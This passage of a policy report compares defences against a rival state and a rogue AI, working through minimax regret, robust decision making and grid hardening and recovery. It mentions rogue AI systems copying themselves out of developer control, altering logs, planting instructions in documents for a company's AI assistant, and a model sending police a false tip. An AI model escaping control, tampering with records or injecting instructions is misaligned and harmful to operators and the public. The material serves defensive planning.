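|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 100 (100) | 100 (60) | 180 (90) | 100 |
| Deterrence | 10 (10) | 40 (40) | 110 (70) | 140 (50) | 70 |
| AI control | 10 (10) | 110 (110) | 40 (0) | 140 (50) | 110 |
| Resilience | 10 (10) | 60 (60) | 60 (20) | 90 (0) | 60 |
| Mixed | 10 (10) | 45 (45) | 85 (45) | 110 (20) | 45 |
| Pre-emption | 60 (60) | 0 (0) | 150 (110) | 160 (70) | 110 |

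Adding pre-emption to the options lowers the best loss in the rival future from 40 to 0. Resilience now has a regret of 60 in that future and the mixed programme has a regret of 45, so the mixed programme wins. The government would never choose pre-emption, which ties for last place, but considering it changes the government's choice from resilience to the mixed programme.

Most people find this absurd. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection early, and Savage compared the result to a customer telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck". The result violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a new option not change the choice among the old ones unless the new one is chosen.

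The government therefore cannot rank its programmes once and then cross off any that turn out to be unavailable. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player who minimises regret is indifferent between three actions but prefers one of them once another is removed. In the defence table, the mixed programme ranks above resilience when pre-emption is available, but below resilience when it is not.

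Menu dependence also makes minimax regret open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best in at least one scenario, someone can make it win by adding a suitable option to the menu. In the first table, every option is strictly the best in one future: doing nothing if there is no attack, deterrence against the rival, AI control against the rogue system, and resilience against both. Someone could therefore make any of them win, including doing nothing.

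A firm that sells deterrent weapons might change the ranking by proposing a scheme that nobody would buy. On the first menu, resilience beats deterrence because its largest regret is 20, compared with 70 for deterrence. The firm then bids for a further scheme, which it says would leave the country 15 better off than before if the rival attacked but would lose 180 in every other future. With this scheme on the menu, the best loss in the rival future is −15, so resilience has a regret of 75 there. The largest regret for deterrence is still 70, in the rogue future, so deterrence now ranks first and the firm gets its contract.

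The problem extends beyond one rule. Anderson and Zachary consider any method of combining regrets that varies smoothly and never ranks an option higher when its regrets rise. They prove that, with at least three options, such a method can satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it amounts to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities. Someone who wants to judge by regret and ignore unchosen options therefore still needs probabilities.

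### The reply to the objection

Savage replied that nobody should claim the rule finds the best option. It is a rule of thumb for people who cannot say what "best" means because they do not trust their own probabilities. He also thought menu dependence was less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might learn that goose was available and settle on duck, as a compromise with members who would now hold out for goose. A cabinet could behave the same way after a general told it that pre-emption was possible.

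Savage also thought the rule acceptable when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with the regret that serious alternatives could leave in futures that common sense does not find nearly incredible. On the first menu, resilience passes this test comfortably, since its largest regret is 20 and no other option's is below 70. Once pre-emption is added, the mixed programme has the smallest largest regret, but its 45 against the next best option's 60 is a weak reason to spend billions. By 1971 Savage had lost faith in the rule altogether, and in the preface to his second edition he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day.

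Other theorists have asked which axioms a person would have to accept to arrive at the rule. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, was early in comparing several rules this way, and Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brought the later work together. Stoye treats menu dependence as the observable sign that a person perceives ambiguity, meaning that they do not feel able to assign probabilities to the futures. On that view, menu dependence comes with the ambiguity, and a person can avoid it only by coming to believe in some set of probabilities.

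The most useful of these axioms for a planner is a weaker version of the one that fails. Anderson and Zachary explain that if, in every future, some existing option is at least as good as a new one, adding the new option cannot change the decision unless the new option is itself chosen. Adding the mixed programme did no harm because it met this condition, but pre-emption was better than every other option in the rival future. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that an option that is worse than a competitor in every future does not affect the regrets of the others. Minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, which salesmen exploit by placing an obviously inferior product beside the one they want to sell.

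Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms single out the worst-case rule only if the possible outcomes in different futures overlap. If every option does worse in one future than any option does elsewhere, a person can ignore that future and still obey the axioms. They found a similar dependence for minimax regret, so the axioms may be a poor guide to futures in which every option does terribly. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps the weaker menu axiom and gives axioms for a dynamically consistent version of minimax regret, in which a plan made in advance still looks right once new evidence arrives.

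The reply is an adequate defense against the charge that the rule is incoherent, because a person can sensibly care about missed opportunities, and what counts as missed depends on what was available. It is a much weaker defense when a government buys from contractors, because someone else may be choosing which options the government compares.

### Publishing the menu

The practical remedy is for the government to publish the list of options along with the result and justify including each one. Few options need close scrutiny, because an option can raise the regrets of the others only if it is the best in some future. Officials should therefore focus on the smallest number in each column and ask who supplied it.

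For each such option, the government should say whether it could carry it out. If pre-emption is illegal, or if ministers would never order it, it is not an available option, and the regret of other options should not be measured against it. Resilience then wins with a regret of 20. If ministers would seriously consider pre-emption, the regret of 60 is a fair measure of what resilience gives up, and leaving pre-emption off the list would make resilience look better than it is. Advocates of resilience may be as tempted to leave options out as weapons firms are to add them.

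The government should also repeat the calculation with each option removed in turn. For the six options in the second table, this would show that resilience wins if pre-emption is removed, and that removing deterrence, AI control or doing nothing does not change the result. A minister would then know that the result depends on whether pre-emption is taken seriously as an option, which is more useful to debate than the difference between scores of 45 and 60.

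Anderson and Zachary also suggest a technical remedy: measuring each option against the median option in each future instead of the best. A single extravagant bid moves the median much less than it moves the minimum. Under this measure, resilience stays ahead of deterrence by 0 to 10 after the weapons firm's bid. The ranking still depends on which options are on the menu, though. On the larger menu, resilience and the mixed programme tie before pre-emption is added, and the mixed programme wins afterwards.

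Officials should compare whole packages of spending rather than single projects. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in one scenario and prevents a loss of 4 in the other. Each project passes when judged alone, because funding it leaves a largest regret of 3 and rejecting it leaves 4. When the two are judged together, funding one leaves a largest regret of 4 and funding both leaves 6, so the rule is to fund only one. A department that assesses projects separately and a treasury that assesses the total can therefore apply the same rule to the same figures and disagree.

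Savage's version of the theory also allows a person to choose an option at random, which can lower the largest expected regret. A government that picked resilience with a probability of about 73 per cent and pre-emption with about 27 per cent would have a largest expected regret of 44, slightly better than the 45 from the mixed programme. Taken literally, the rule can therefore favour odd choices. No government could defend drawing lots over whether to strike a foreign power, so the tables treat each option as something a government either does or does not do.

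### Bringing likelihood back in

The regret formula contains no probabilities, so under minimax regret an unlikely future on the list can determine the choice as easily as a likely one. This makes the rule attractive when people cannot agree on the odds, but it also means the rule ignores anything they do know about them.

In an example Savage gave from the 1950s, somebody offers an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret you should toss a coin to decide whether to accept, because the regret from wrongly betting equals the regret from wrongly refusing. Anyone who knew anything about cars would have refused. In the defence case, suppose that exactly one attacker will strike, with only one chance in a thousand that it will be the rogue system. On the first menu deterrence then has an expected loss of about 40 and resilience a loss of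 60. A government using minimax regret would still choose resilience, accepting about 20 more in expected loss to guard against an attack it considers very unlikely.

The rule can even select an option that does not have the lowest expected loss at any odds. On the full menu, if exactly one attacker will strike, resilience has a lower expected loss than the mixed programme when the chance that the attacker is the rival is 60 per cent or less, and pre-emption has a lower one when that chance is 60 per cent or more. Minimax regret still selects the mixed programme. A minister who wanted to defend that choice by its expected loss would have to argue that there was some chance of no attack at all. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three options and three scenarios.

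Analysts who leave out probabilities must still judge which futures are plausible. Great Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax regret for years to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for a coming winter. In its 2015 report, the operator weighed the cost of capacity, £49,000 per megawatt, against the cost of power cuts, £17,000 per megawatt-hour of unmet demand, across 19 scenarios. Anderson and Zachary showed that the recommended capacity, 47.8 gigawatts, depended only on the two most extreme scenarios, one at either end. Changing any of the other 17 would not have affected the result, provided that none became more extreme than those two. In 2021 the panel of experts that reviews the reports was still worried about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

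A planner who puts a wild scenario in the table makes a judgement about its likelihood without having to state it. For AI, somebody has to decide to include a rogue system capable of £100 billion of damage but leave out one capable of £10 trillion.

A government can use partial knowledge of the odds with a method that Anderson and Zachary describe. The parties write down whatever they can agree on, such as that one scenario is at least as likely as another, or that a scenario has at least some minimum probability. Many sets of probabilities will fit those statements. For each option, the government finds the set that makes expected regret largest, then chooses the option for which that figure is smallest. If the parties agree on nothing, this is ordinary minimax regret, because the worst set puts all the probability on one scenario. If they agree on every probability, the method chooses the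 option with the lowest expected loss.

Even a weak agreement about which threat is more likely can change which option ranks first. If the full menu, including pre-emption, is available and the parties agree only that an attack by a rogue system alone is at least as likely as one by the rival alone, the worst permitted case for resilience splits the probability evenly between those two futures. Its expected regret is then (60 + 20) / 2 = 40. The mixed programme has a regret of 45 in both futures, so its expected regret is 45 under any split between them, and resilience again ranks first. If the parties instead agreed that the rival was at least as likely, the worst case for resilience would return to 60 and the mixed programme would stay ahead.

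*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) attaches a weight to each candidate set of probabilities, so that a far-fetched opinion about the attacker counts for less than a well-supported one but is not discarded. This suits a government whose advisers range from people with classified evidence about a rival's plans to people with a hunch, although someone in the government still has to judge which opinions are well supported.

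## Stress-testing the choice across many futures

In the tables of losses, resilience always cost £10 billion and prevented half the damage a rogue AI would do, but nobody knows either figure. Robust decision-making (RDM) tests candidate policies against many futures to find the conditions under which each one fails. This shows how wrong such figures can be before the choice of policy changes.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out robust decision making (RDM) in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, later explained how a government might use it for national security. Analysts using RDM start with the policies, look for the assumptions that would make each one fail, and try to repair the policy. The usual approach is to try to agree on what the future will be like,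 then look for the best policy. With RDM, officials who will never agree on the assumptions may still agree on a decision. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

### The steps of RDM

The government and its analysts first sort everything that matters to the decision into four lists:

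- uncertainties it cannot control, such as how capable a rogue AI would be
- options, such as deterrence or spare transformers
- causal relationships, such as how far a separate control network slows an intruder
- measures of success, such as money lost or days without power

The same item can belong on different lists for different people. An AI company chooses its own safeguards, but an electricity company has to treat them as an uncertainty. The third list leaves room for disagreement about how the world works. If one official thinks attacks spread mainly through suppliers and another thinks they spread through stolen passwords, the analysts can run both versions.

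Analysts then calculate how every option performs in hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is more detailed than the four in the tables because it includes a value for every uncertainty. In one, for example, the rival might attack while resilience costs £20 billion and stops a third of the damage. Analysts often choose the futures by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads them evenly over the range of each uncertainty. They don't assign probabilities at this stage.

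Next, the planners look for what the failures have in common. An algorithm such as the Patient Rule Induction Method searches the results for a simple description of the cases where an option does badly. It might find that a programme fails whenever it costs more than a certain amount and the attacker has inside help. The planners use that description to revise the option, then test it against the futures again.

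The analysts bring in odds only after these rounds, by showing how each option's regret changes as the bad conditions become more likely. Popper illustrates this with four options. One does well when the bad conditions are unlikely, and another does better when they are likely. A third, perhaps a hybrid of those two, is second best across most of the range. A search for the optimum would probably pass over this third option, but it "fails gracefully", meaning it does less harm when the government has guessed wrong.

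*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early use of this process, in which Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and the two together. The researchers simulated a varied population of energy users and selected 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a much larger number. They then narrowed the uncertainties to the five that mattered most to the choice. The combined policy was preferable when two things were both at least moderately likely: high damage from climate change, and an economy that broke the classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. Policymakers could therefore decide whether to add a subsidy by judging how likely those two conditions were.

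Minimax regret selects, from a fixed list, the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Robust decision making (RDM) often uses regret too, but analysts examine it across the whole range of futures and can revise or add options as they go. RDM mainly produces an account of where each option fails, and the government still makes the choice.

### Where resilience fails

The invented losses from the defence table are enough for a small version of the exercise. The options are doing nothing, deterrence, AI control, resilience, and the mixed programme of deterrence and resilience. This version leaves out pre-emption. It also leaves out the future with both attackers, because including it would require another assumption about how the two kinds of damage combine.

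Let *c* be the cost of resilience in billions of pounds (10 in the base case) and *e* the share of a rogue AI's damage that resilience prevents (0.5 in the base case). Resilience loses *c* if neither attacker strikes, *c* + 50 if the rival does, and *c* + 100(1 − *e*) if the rogue AI does. The smallest losses from the other options in these three cases are 0, 40 and 40, so the regrets of resilience are *c*, *c* + 10 and *c* + 60 − 100*e*.

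The mixed programme's largest regret is 45. Resilience has a larger one, and loses, when

*c* > 35 or *c* > 100*e* − 15.

If *e* is above 0.95, resilience can become the best option against a rogue AI, which raises the first limit slightly. The table gives the largest regret of resilience for 16 combinations.

| Cost of resilience | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.3 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
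| 10 | 60 (loses) | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 70 (loses) | 50 (loses) | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 80 (loses) | 60 (loses) | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 90 (loses) | 70 (loses) | 50 (loses) | 50 (loses) |

If resilience prevents half the damage, its cost can rise from 10 to 35 before it stops being the best choice. At a cost of 10, it stops being the best choice if the share of damage it prevents, *e*, falls below 0.25. The original result therefore holds despite fairly large errors in either figure, but smaller errors in both at once can reverse it.

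This calculation lowers *e* for resilience but leaves the mixed programme's losses unchanged, even though half of that programme is resilience. An AI that could defeat the full resilience programme would presumably defeat the half-sized one too. If the mixed programme weakens in proportion, its loss to a rogue AI becomes 110 − 50*e*. At a cost of 10, resilience then does better than the mixed programme for any *e* above zero, and the limit of 0.25 seems to disappear.

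But a government worried about low *e* would be unlikely to pair resilience with deterrence, which does nothing against a rogue AI. It would pair resilience with AI control instead. Suppose this second mixed programme mirrors the first, with losses of 10 if neither attacker strikes, 85 against the rival and 45 against the rogue AI. Its largest regret is 45, in the rival future, where *e* makes no difference. Resilience at a cost of 10 does worse than this programme when *e* is below 0.25, so the limit applies again, with a better justification. Below that limit, the government should move some of the resilience money into AI control.

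### Different measures of robustness

Popper calls a plan robust if it performs well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide variety of plausible futures. This definition doesn't specify what counts as performing well or how wide the variety must be, and analysts have answered both questions in many ways.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) breaks every measure of robustness into three choices. The analyst first decides what to record in each future, such as the loss, the regret, or only whether the result was acceptable. The analyst then decides which futures count, from the worst one alone to all of them. Finally, if more than one future counts, the analyst decides how to combine the results, for example by averaging them or measuring how widely they vary.

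These choices can change the winner even when nobody disputes the losses. With *c* and *e* at their base values and both mixed programmes on the menu, five measures give these results:

| Measure | First place | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest largest regret | Resilience | 20 |
| Lowest average loss | Resilience | 43 |
| Lowest loss in the best future | Doing nothing | 10 |
| Most futures with a loss of 70 or less | Resilience | 3 of 3 |
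| Most futures with a loss of 50 or less | Deterrence, AI control and both mixed programmes (tied) | 1 of 3 |

Few people would choose a defence policy by how well it does in its best future. The last two measures are more troubling, because the only difference between them is how much loss the country can bear. With resilience, the country loses 60 whichever attacker it faces. If a loss of 60 would bring down the banking system and a loss of 50 would not, resilience alone is a poor choice.

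Earlier studies, mostly of water and climate policy, differ on how much the choice of measure or method affects the result. Herman and colleagues (2015), cited by McPhail and colleagues, found that the measure could significantly affect which option came first, although two regret-based measures tended to agree. Lempert and Collins (2007) found that maximising expected utility, taking precautions and applying RDM gave similar results. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which tested five measures on European energy policy, advises analysts to use several. That is sensible advice here too, provided the government picks the measures before it sees which option ranks first on each.

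### An AI that hardening barely slows

A low value of *e* describes an AI so capable that hardening barely slows it. It might find new software flaws faster than engineers could repair old ones, or ruin the backups before anyone noticed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far less capable, since the company detected and removed them within days.

Some people think this case should decide the policy because it has the worst losses. The table keeps a rogue AI's damage at 100 however capable it is, which is probably too low. If there were a 2 per cent chance of a system that would do 10,000 of damage, the expected loss would be 200, more than any figure in the defence tables. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, wants far more preparation for the failure of safeguards, but accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for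 existential risk (human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). On this view, the government should spend its money on stopping such a system from being built or escaping.

A terrible future should affect the choice only if some option would do better in it. Let *k* be the share of a rogue AI's damage that AI control prevents (0.7 in the table), and *e* the share that resilience prevents. When both programmes cost 10, the regret of resilience against a rogue AI is 100(*k* − *e*). The programme that pairs resilience with AI control overtakes resilience alone only when this regret exceeds 45, which requires both a low *e* and AI control that still works.

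A rogue AI that can get past a hardened grid may also get past inspectors and shutdown tools. If neither resilience nor AI control prevents any of the damage it does, the rival state is the only attacker the government can do anything about. Deterrence then beats resilience, because its largest regret is 10, compared with 20 for resilience. Expecting an unstoppable AI is therefore not a reason to choose AI control.

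The dispute therefore depends on whether control would work where hardening fails. There is good reason to think it could, because an inspector can stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous system while the system is still too weak to resist, whereas the electricity company has to defend against it at full strength. The July attack is slight evidence against this, since Hugging Face noticed the agents before OpenAI did. But we can infer little about a far more capable system from one incident with present-day agents.

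Rogue systems may also fall between the agents of July and an unstoppable AI. Mengesha considers a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself smarter. Hardened networks and tested backups could help a great deal against such a model. Prevention that works 99 per cent of the time would still let some failures through, and the government would need something already in place when they happened.

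One weakness of this exercise is that it treats *e* as fixed, like the height of a flood. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, observes that resilient design does not depend on predicting the event. Where the threat can adapt, including "out-of-control reasoning systems", he recommends also considering strategies made for adversaries. Analysts spread their test cases evenly, but a capable attacker would look for cases where the defence fails, so a government that measures *e* at 0.5 in a drill should expect a lower figure in a real attack.

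The possibility of a very capable AI is a strong reason to fund some AI control alongside resilience, but a weak reason to give up resilience, at least until someone can show that control would hold against the same system.

### The dispute over "good enough"

RDM's developers often recommend robust satisficing, which means the government chooses the option that is good enough across the widest range of futures. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that meets a set standard. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend the rule by arguing that when the odds are unknown, people who believe they are maximising expected value may be deceiving themselves.

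Mogensen and Thorstad raise two objections. One is that the rule may bring back the probabilities that RDM was meant to avoid. An analyst who says that an option is good enough in most futures has to count them, and the count depends on how the analyst spaced them. Suppose resilience costs 10 and its competitor is the programme that pairs it with AI control. If the analyst tests values of *e* evenly from 0 to 1, resilience wins in 75 per cent of cases, but if the range is 0 to 0.5, it wins in only half. Choosing the range therefore affects the result much as assigning probabilities would. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged that their own robustness rule was equivalent to treating all the possibilities as equally likely and scoring each result as a pass or a fail.

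Analysts who test an option against many probability distributions, instead of many futures, can reply that if the evidence is too poor to support any single distribution, none of them is the correct one. Counting the distributions that favour an option is then different from estimating the chance that the option is right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and they admit that it does not help analysts who count futures, because exactly one future will come true.

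A simpler defence is to ignore the count and use the failure region. On the figures above, resilience loses when *e* is below 0.25, however many cases the analyst ran. A minister still has to judge the probability that *e* is that low, but this is a much narrower task than forecasting the course of AI.

The other objection is that a government can seek robustness without settling for "good enough". It could choose the option that is best under the largest share of the possible odds, roughly the rule Martin Starr proposed in 1966. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that similar options can split that share, just as candidates with similar supporters can split the vote in an election.

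The analogy works for the defence programmes. Suppose exactly one attacker will strike, and treat each probability from 0 to 1 that the attacker is the rival as a voter who backs the option with the lowest expected loss. If both mixed programmes are left out, resilience gets 43 per cent of the vote and deterrence and AI control get 29 per cent each. Suppose a contractor then offers resilience in two versions. One loses 58 if the rival attacks and 62 if a rogue AI does, and the other loses 62 and 58. Each version gets 23 per cent, so deterrence and AI control tie for first place with 27 per cent each. Resilience no longer wins because the two versions split its vote, although one or the other is still best across 45 per cent of the range.

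Under approval voting, each voter supports every option that meets a standard. If the standard is an expected loss of 70 or less, both versions of resilience get every vote and deterrence gets 43 per cent. Satisficing works like approval voting, so it doesn't split the vote between the two versions of resilience.

But this defence needs a fixed standard, and RDM studies usually define "good enough" by regret, which changes when someone adds an option. Lempert, Popper and Bankes preferred regret because decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection from vote-splitting matters more, and they add that an outcome is no less catastrophic because nothing could have prevented it. Similarly, Popper notes in a footnote that an option with no regret can still lead to a bad outcome.

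A fixed limit on losses would also be a stricter test of resilience than regret. If the government will not accept a loss above 70, resilience at a cost of 10 fails once *e* drops below 0.4, well before another option does better on regret. For attacks that could kill many people, a fixed limit seems the better test, and the government could then use regret to choose among the options that pass. If none passes, it needs a better option.

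Even so, the election argument shows only that choosing a "good enough" option beats one way of looking for the best. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting methods that set no such threshold might do better still.

Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, later offered another response. He treats RDM as a heuristic, a practical procedure that suits institutions because they can carry out long analyses, must deliberate in groups and have to explain their decisions. On this view, RDM does not define the right choice, so it need not conflict with theories that do. But as he and Mogensen had already noted, a heuristic needs evidence that it works, and nobody has yet seen the long-term results of policies chosen with RDM. A five-year defence budget would produce some evidence sooner than a climate plan for the next century.

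### RDM in AI policy

People working on AI policy have so far recommended this approach more than they have used it. Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies need RDM's practice of testing plans against many futures, and proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicting plans. The registry would provide useful raw material for RDM, but the proposal does not include simulations or compare the cost of different defences.

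Others have suggested an open computer model that policy institutes could adapt to test their own plans for AI, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of resilience against AI attack. Popper wrote in 2022 that the American national security establishment had no complete example of RDM either. The exercise with *c* and *e* varies two numbers in an invented table, so it is not such a study.

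A proper study is possible without good simulations. Popper suggests asking experts and planners to state what they think causes what, then testing their disagreements like any other uncertainty. A grid engineer might say that a separate control network would delay an intruder for a week, while a security researcher might say an hour. Popper defends such models against the charge that they are ad hoc by arguing that officials already argue from similar models without writing them down.

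The experts would be guessing about rogue AI, because they have seen so little of it, and their estimates of *e* might range from near zero to well over 0.5. The study could still identify which disagreements affect the choice. If *e* stayed above 0.25 under both the engineer's week and the researcher's hour, the government could buy the separate network without settling who was right.

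## Hardening software and restoring essential services

A separate control network is one of many purchases that could raise *e*, the share of an attack's damage that resilience prevents. For software and the services that depend on it, a government or company can buy protection in four layers:

- removing flaws, so that an attacker has fewer ways in
- limiting spread, so that an intruder on one machine cannot easily reach the others
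- running the service without the damaged system
- rebuilding the system

Removing flaws and limiting spread are hardening. Running without the system and rebuilding it are recovery capacity.

Hardening software and restoring services are especially difficult against a patient state or an AI that leaves copies of itself on the systems its victim is trying to restore. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. The AI threat is still largely hypothetical, and a substation doesn't have the hardware to run a large model. An AI would more likely leave a small program there that connects to the model elsewhere, or just keep a stolen password that lets it return.

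### Removing flaws

Companies mostly remove software flaws by patching. The supplier releases a corrected version and the operator installs it, and either can be slow. Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but many companies still had not installed it when the NotPetya malware exploited the flaw that June. Electricity companies have more reason than most to delay, because installing a patch can mean taking equipment out of service. Some of their older systems may also be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls, according to a security executive quoted in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

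Developers can also avoid whole classes of flaw by choosing a safer programming language. In older languages such as C, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers use such mistakes to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them. Google reported that memory flaws fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, after its developers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Rewriting old code is expensive, though Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists it among the jobs that AI models could do.

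In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it, with a computer checking every step. In 2009 Australian researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 11 person-years, not counting the tools they built first. A full operating system has tens of millions of lines, so for now the method suits small, critical components, such as the gateway between an electricity company's office and control networks.

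Hardening software does not stop an attacker who logs in with a valid password. According to ITPro, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, attacks on remote services, phishing, or misuse of valid accounts. Phishing and account misuse can succeed even when a company's software has no flaws.

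Patching also does little about a patient state that already has access, although it can stop the state from getting back in once someone finds and removes that access. Likewise, a patch will not delete anything an AI has left behind, but without one the AI can return by the same route as soon as the company reconnects its systems.

### Limiting spread

To limit how far an intruder can spread, a company divides its network into zones, allows only approved kinds of traffic between them, and gives each account only the access its user needs. An intruder who steals a receptionist's password then gets little beyond the receptionist's files. Where data only needs to travel one way, such as from a substation to the billing office, the company can install a device that physically cannot carry data back.

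Separation also makes patching more effective. Suppose a company has 30 exploitable flaws and a 95 per cent chance of fixing each one. If a single open flaw is enough to get in, an attacker who can find them all has a 79 per cent chance of success (1 − 0.95³⁰). If the same flaws are split evenly across three barriers and the attacker must cross all three, the chance falls to about 6 per cent ((1 − 0.95¹⁰)³). This assumes that the barriers fail independently, so an administrator's password that works at all three would undo most of the benefit.

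Real networks often have such passwords. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) summarises tests in which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time. At the government body, the testers got in through default passwords, then exploited a badly configured service that let any user request a digital certificate in someone else's name. They took over the Windows domain, which controls logins and permissions, at both organisations. Staff at one had noticed the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the testers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

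A patient state can spend years collecting passwords and learning which machines connect to which. If credentials expire, it has to keep renewing its access, and each renewal is a chance to catch it. Investigators also need records that go back far enough, because a company that deletes its logs after 90 days will learn little about a break-in five years ago. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga recommends keeping logs for longer and storing them where an AI agent cannot alter them. He cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. His firm has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice seems sound against both states and rogue AI systems.

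In defending against an AI, restricting outgoing connections matters as much as restricting incoming ones. If a program the AI leaves on a machine cannot reach the model, the program can do only what its code already allows. Machines powerful enough to run a capable model need tighter restrictions, because a copy of the model running there might not need to contact anything else.

### Running without the damaged system

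An electricity company can send engineers to operate substation switches by hand, and a hospital can go back to paper records. Both need staff who remember how, equipment that still has manual controls, and a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the damaged network, such as radio or satellite phones.

Governments need the same fallback. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends a physical operations centre where agencies could work side by side, because a large attack would probably degrade digital communications. The case for such a centre is the same whether the attacker is a state, a terrorist group or an individual.

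Manual operation is the least sensitive of the four layers to hidden access. Once an engineer has switched a circuit breaker to local control, neither a spy's five-year-old login nor a program left behind by an AI can open it. The crews are easier to attack. An AI could imitate a controller's voice and order an engineer to cut off a district, so crews need passphrases or a number to call back. Manual operation is also slow and takes many people, so it can keep essential services going for days or weeks but isn't a permanent replacement.

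### Rebuilding

To rebuild, a company disconnects the affected machines and sets up a new network that has never been connected to the old one. It wipes each machine, reinstalls the software from the supplier's original copy, and checks the supplier's digital signature. It has to rebuild the login system early because almost everything else depends on it. The company then replaces every password and key, restores its data from offline backups, and reconnects services one at a time while watching for anything unusual.

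Keeping backups offline prevents an intruder from deleting them. But if a state broke into a company's systems five years ago and the oldest backup is from last year, every backup may contain a backdoor the state planted. The remedy is to restore only data from the backups, such as customer records and equipment settings, and get programs from another source. Malicious code can also survive a disk wipe if it is in a machine's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, so the company may have to reload the firmware or replace the machine.

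The same procedure should remove most of what an AI leaves behind. A file containing a model does nothing until a program runs it, so restoring data without programs makes an accidental restart less likely. But an AI could still leave instructions in ordinary documents for the company's own AI assistant to read and follow after the rebuild. A rebuild also doesn't affect copies of the AI on servers elsewhere, just as it doesn't affect the spies at their headquarters.

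Cleaning machines is a poor alternative to wiping them. If technicians clean each of 45,000 computers with 99.99 per cent reliability, the chance that all of them are clean is about 1 per cent.

After a total blackout, most power stations need electricity for their pumps and controls before they can generate any. Engineers therefore begin with a few stations that can start from batteries, diesel generators or stored water. They use these to power nearby lines and restart other stations, reconnecting customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand in balance. Separate sections of the grid recover this way, and engineers join them once their frequencies match. After a voltage failure blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators restored the transmission grids in about 16 hours, with help from connections to France and Morocco. British rules require the system operator to be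 able, by the end of 2026, to restore 60 per cent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

Those small islands are fragile, and an intruder who could still send commands might collapse them again. After an attack, the operator should disconnect or rebuild its control software before the restart, or direct the restart by telephone.

### Three failures with different causes

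Three well-documented failures give some idea of whether recovery depends on who or what caused the damage.

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. The American government later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The hackers had got in through phishing emails at least six months earlier and used stolen logins to reach the control systems. They opened circuit breakers remotely, wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls, and corrupted the firmware of devices that carried commands to the substations. The distributors sent crews to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, but months later they were still running parts of the network manually.

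NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program whose supplier the attackers had compromised. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for this too. The malware looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread automatically, partly by stealing passwords from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger a whole network of patched ones. It soon reached companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

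After a malware attack, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, according to its chairman. Staff handled cargo manually in the meantime, and volumes fell by only about a fifth. Maersk had backups of many servers but none of the domain controllers, which manage logins. Its engineers found one intact controller in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the malware arrived. Colleagues flew its data to England. The attack cost the company $250–300 million.

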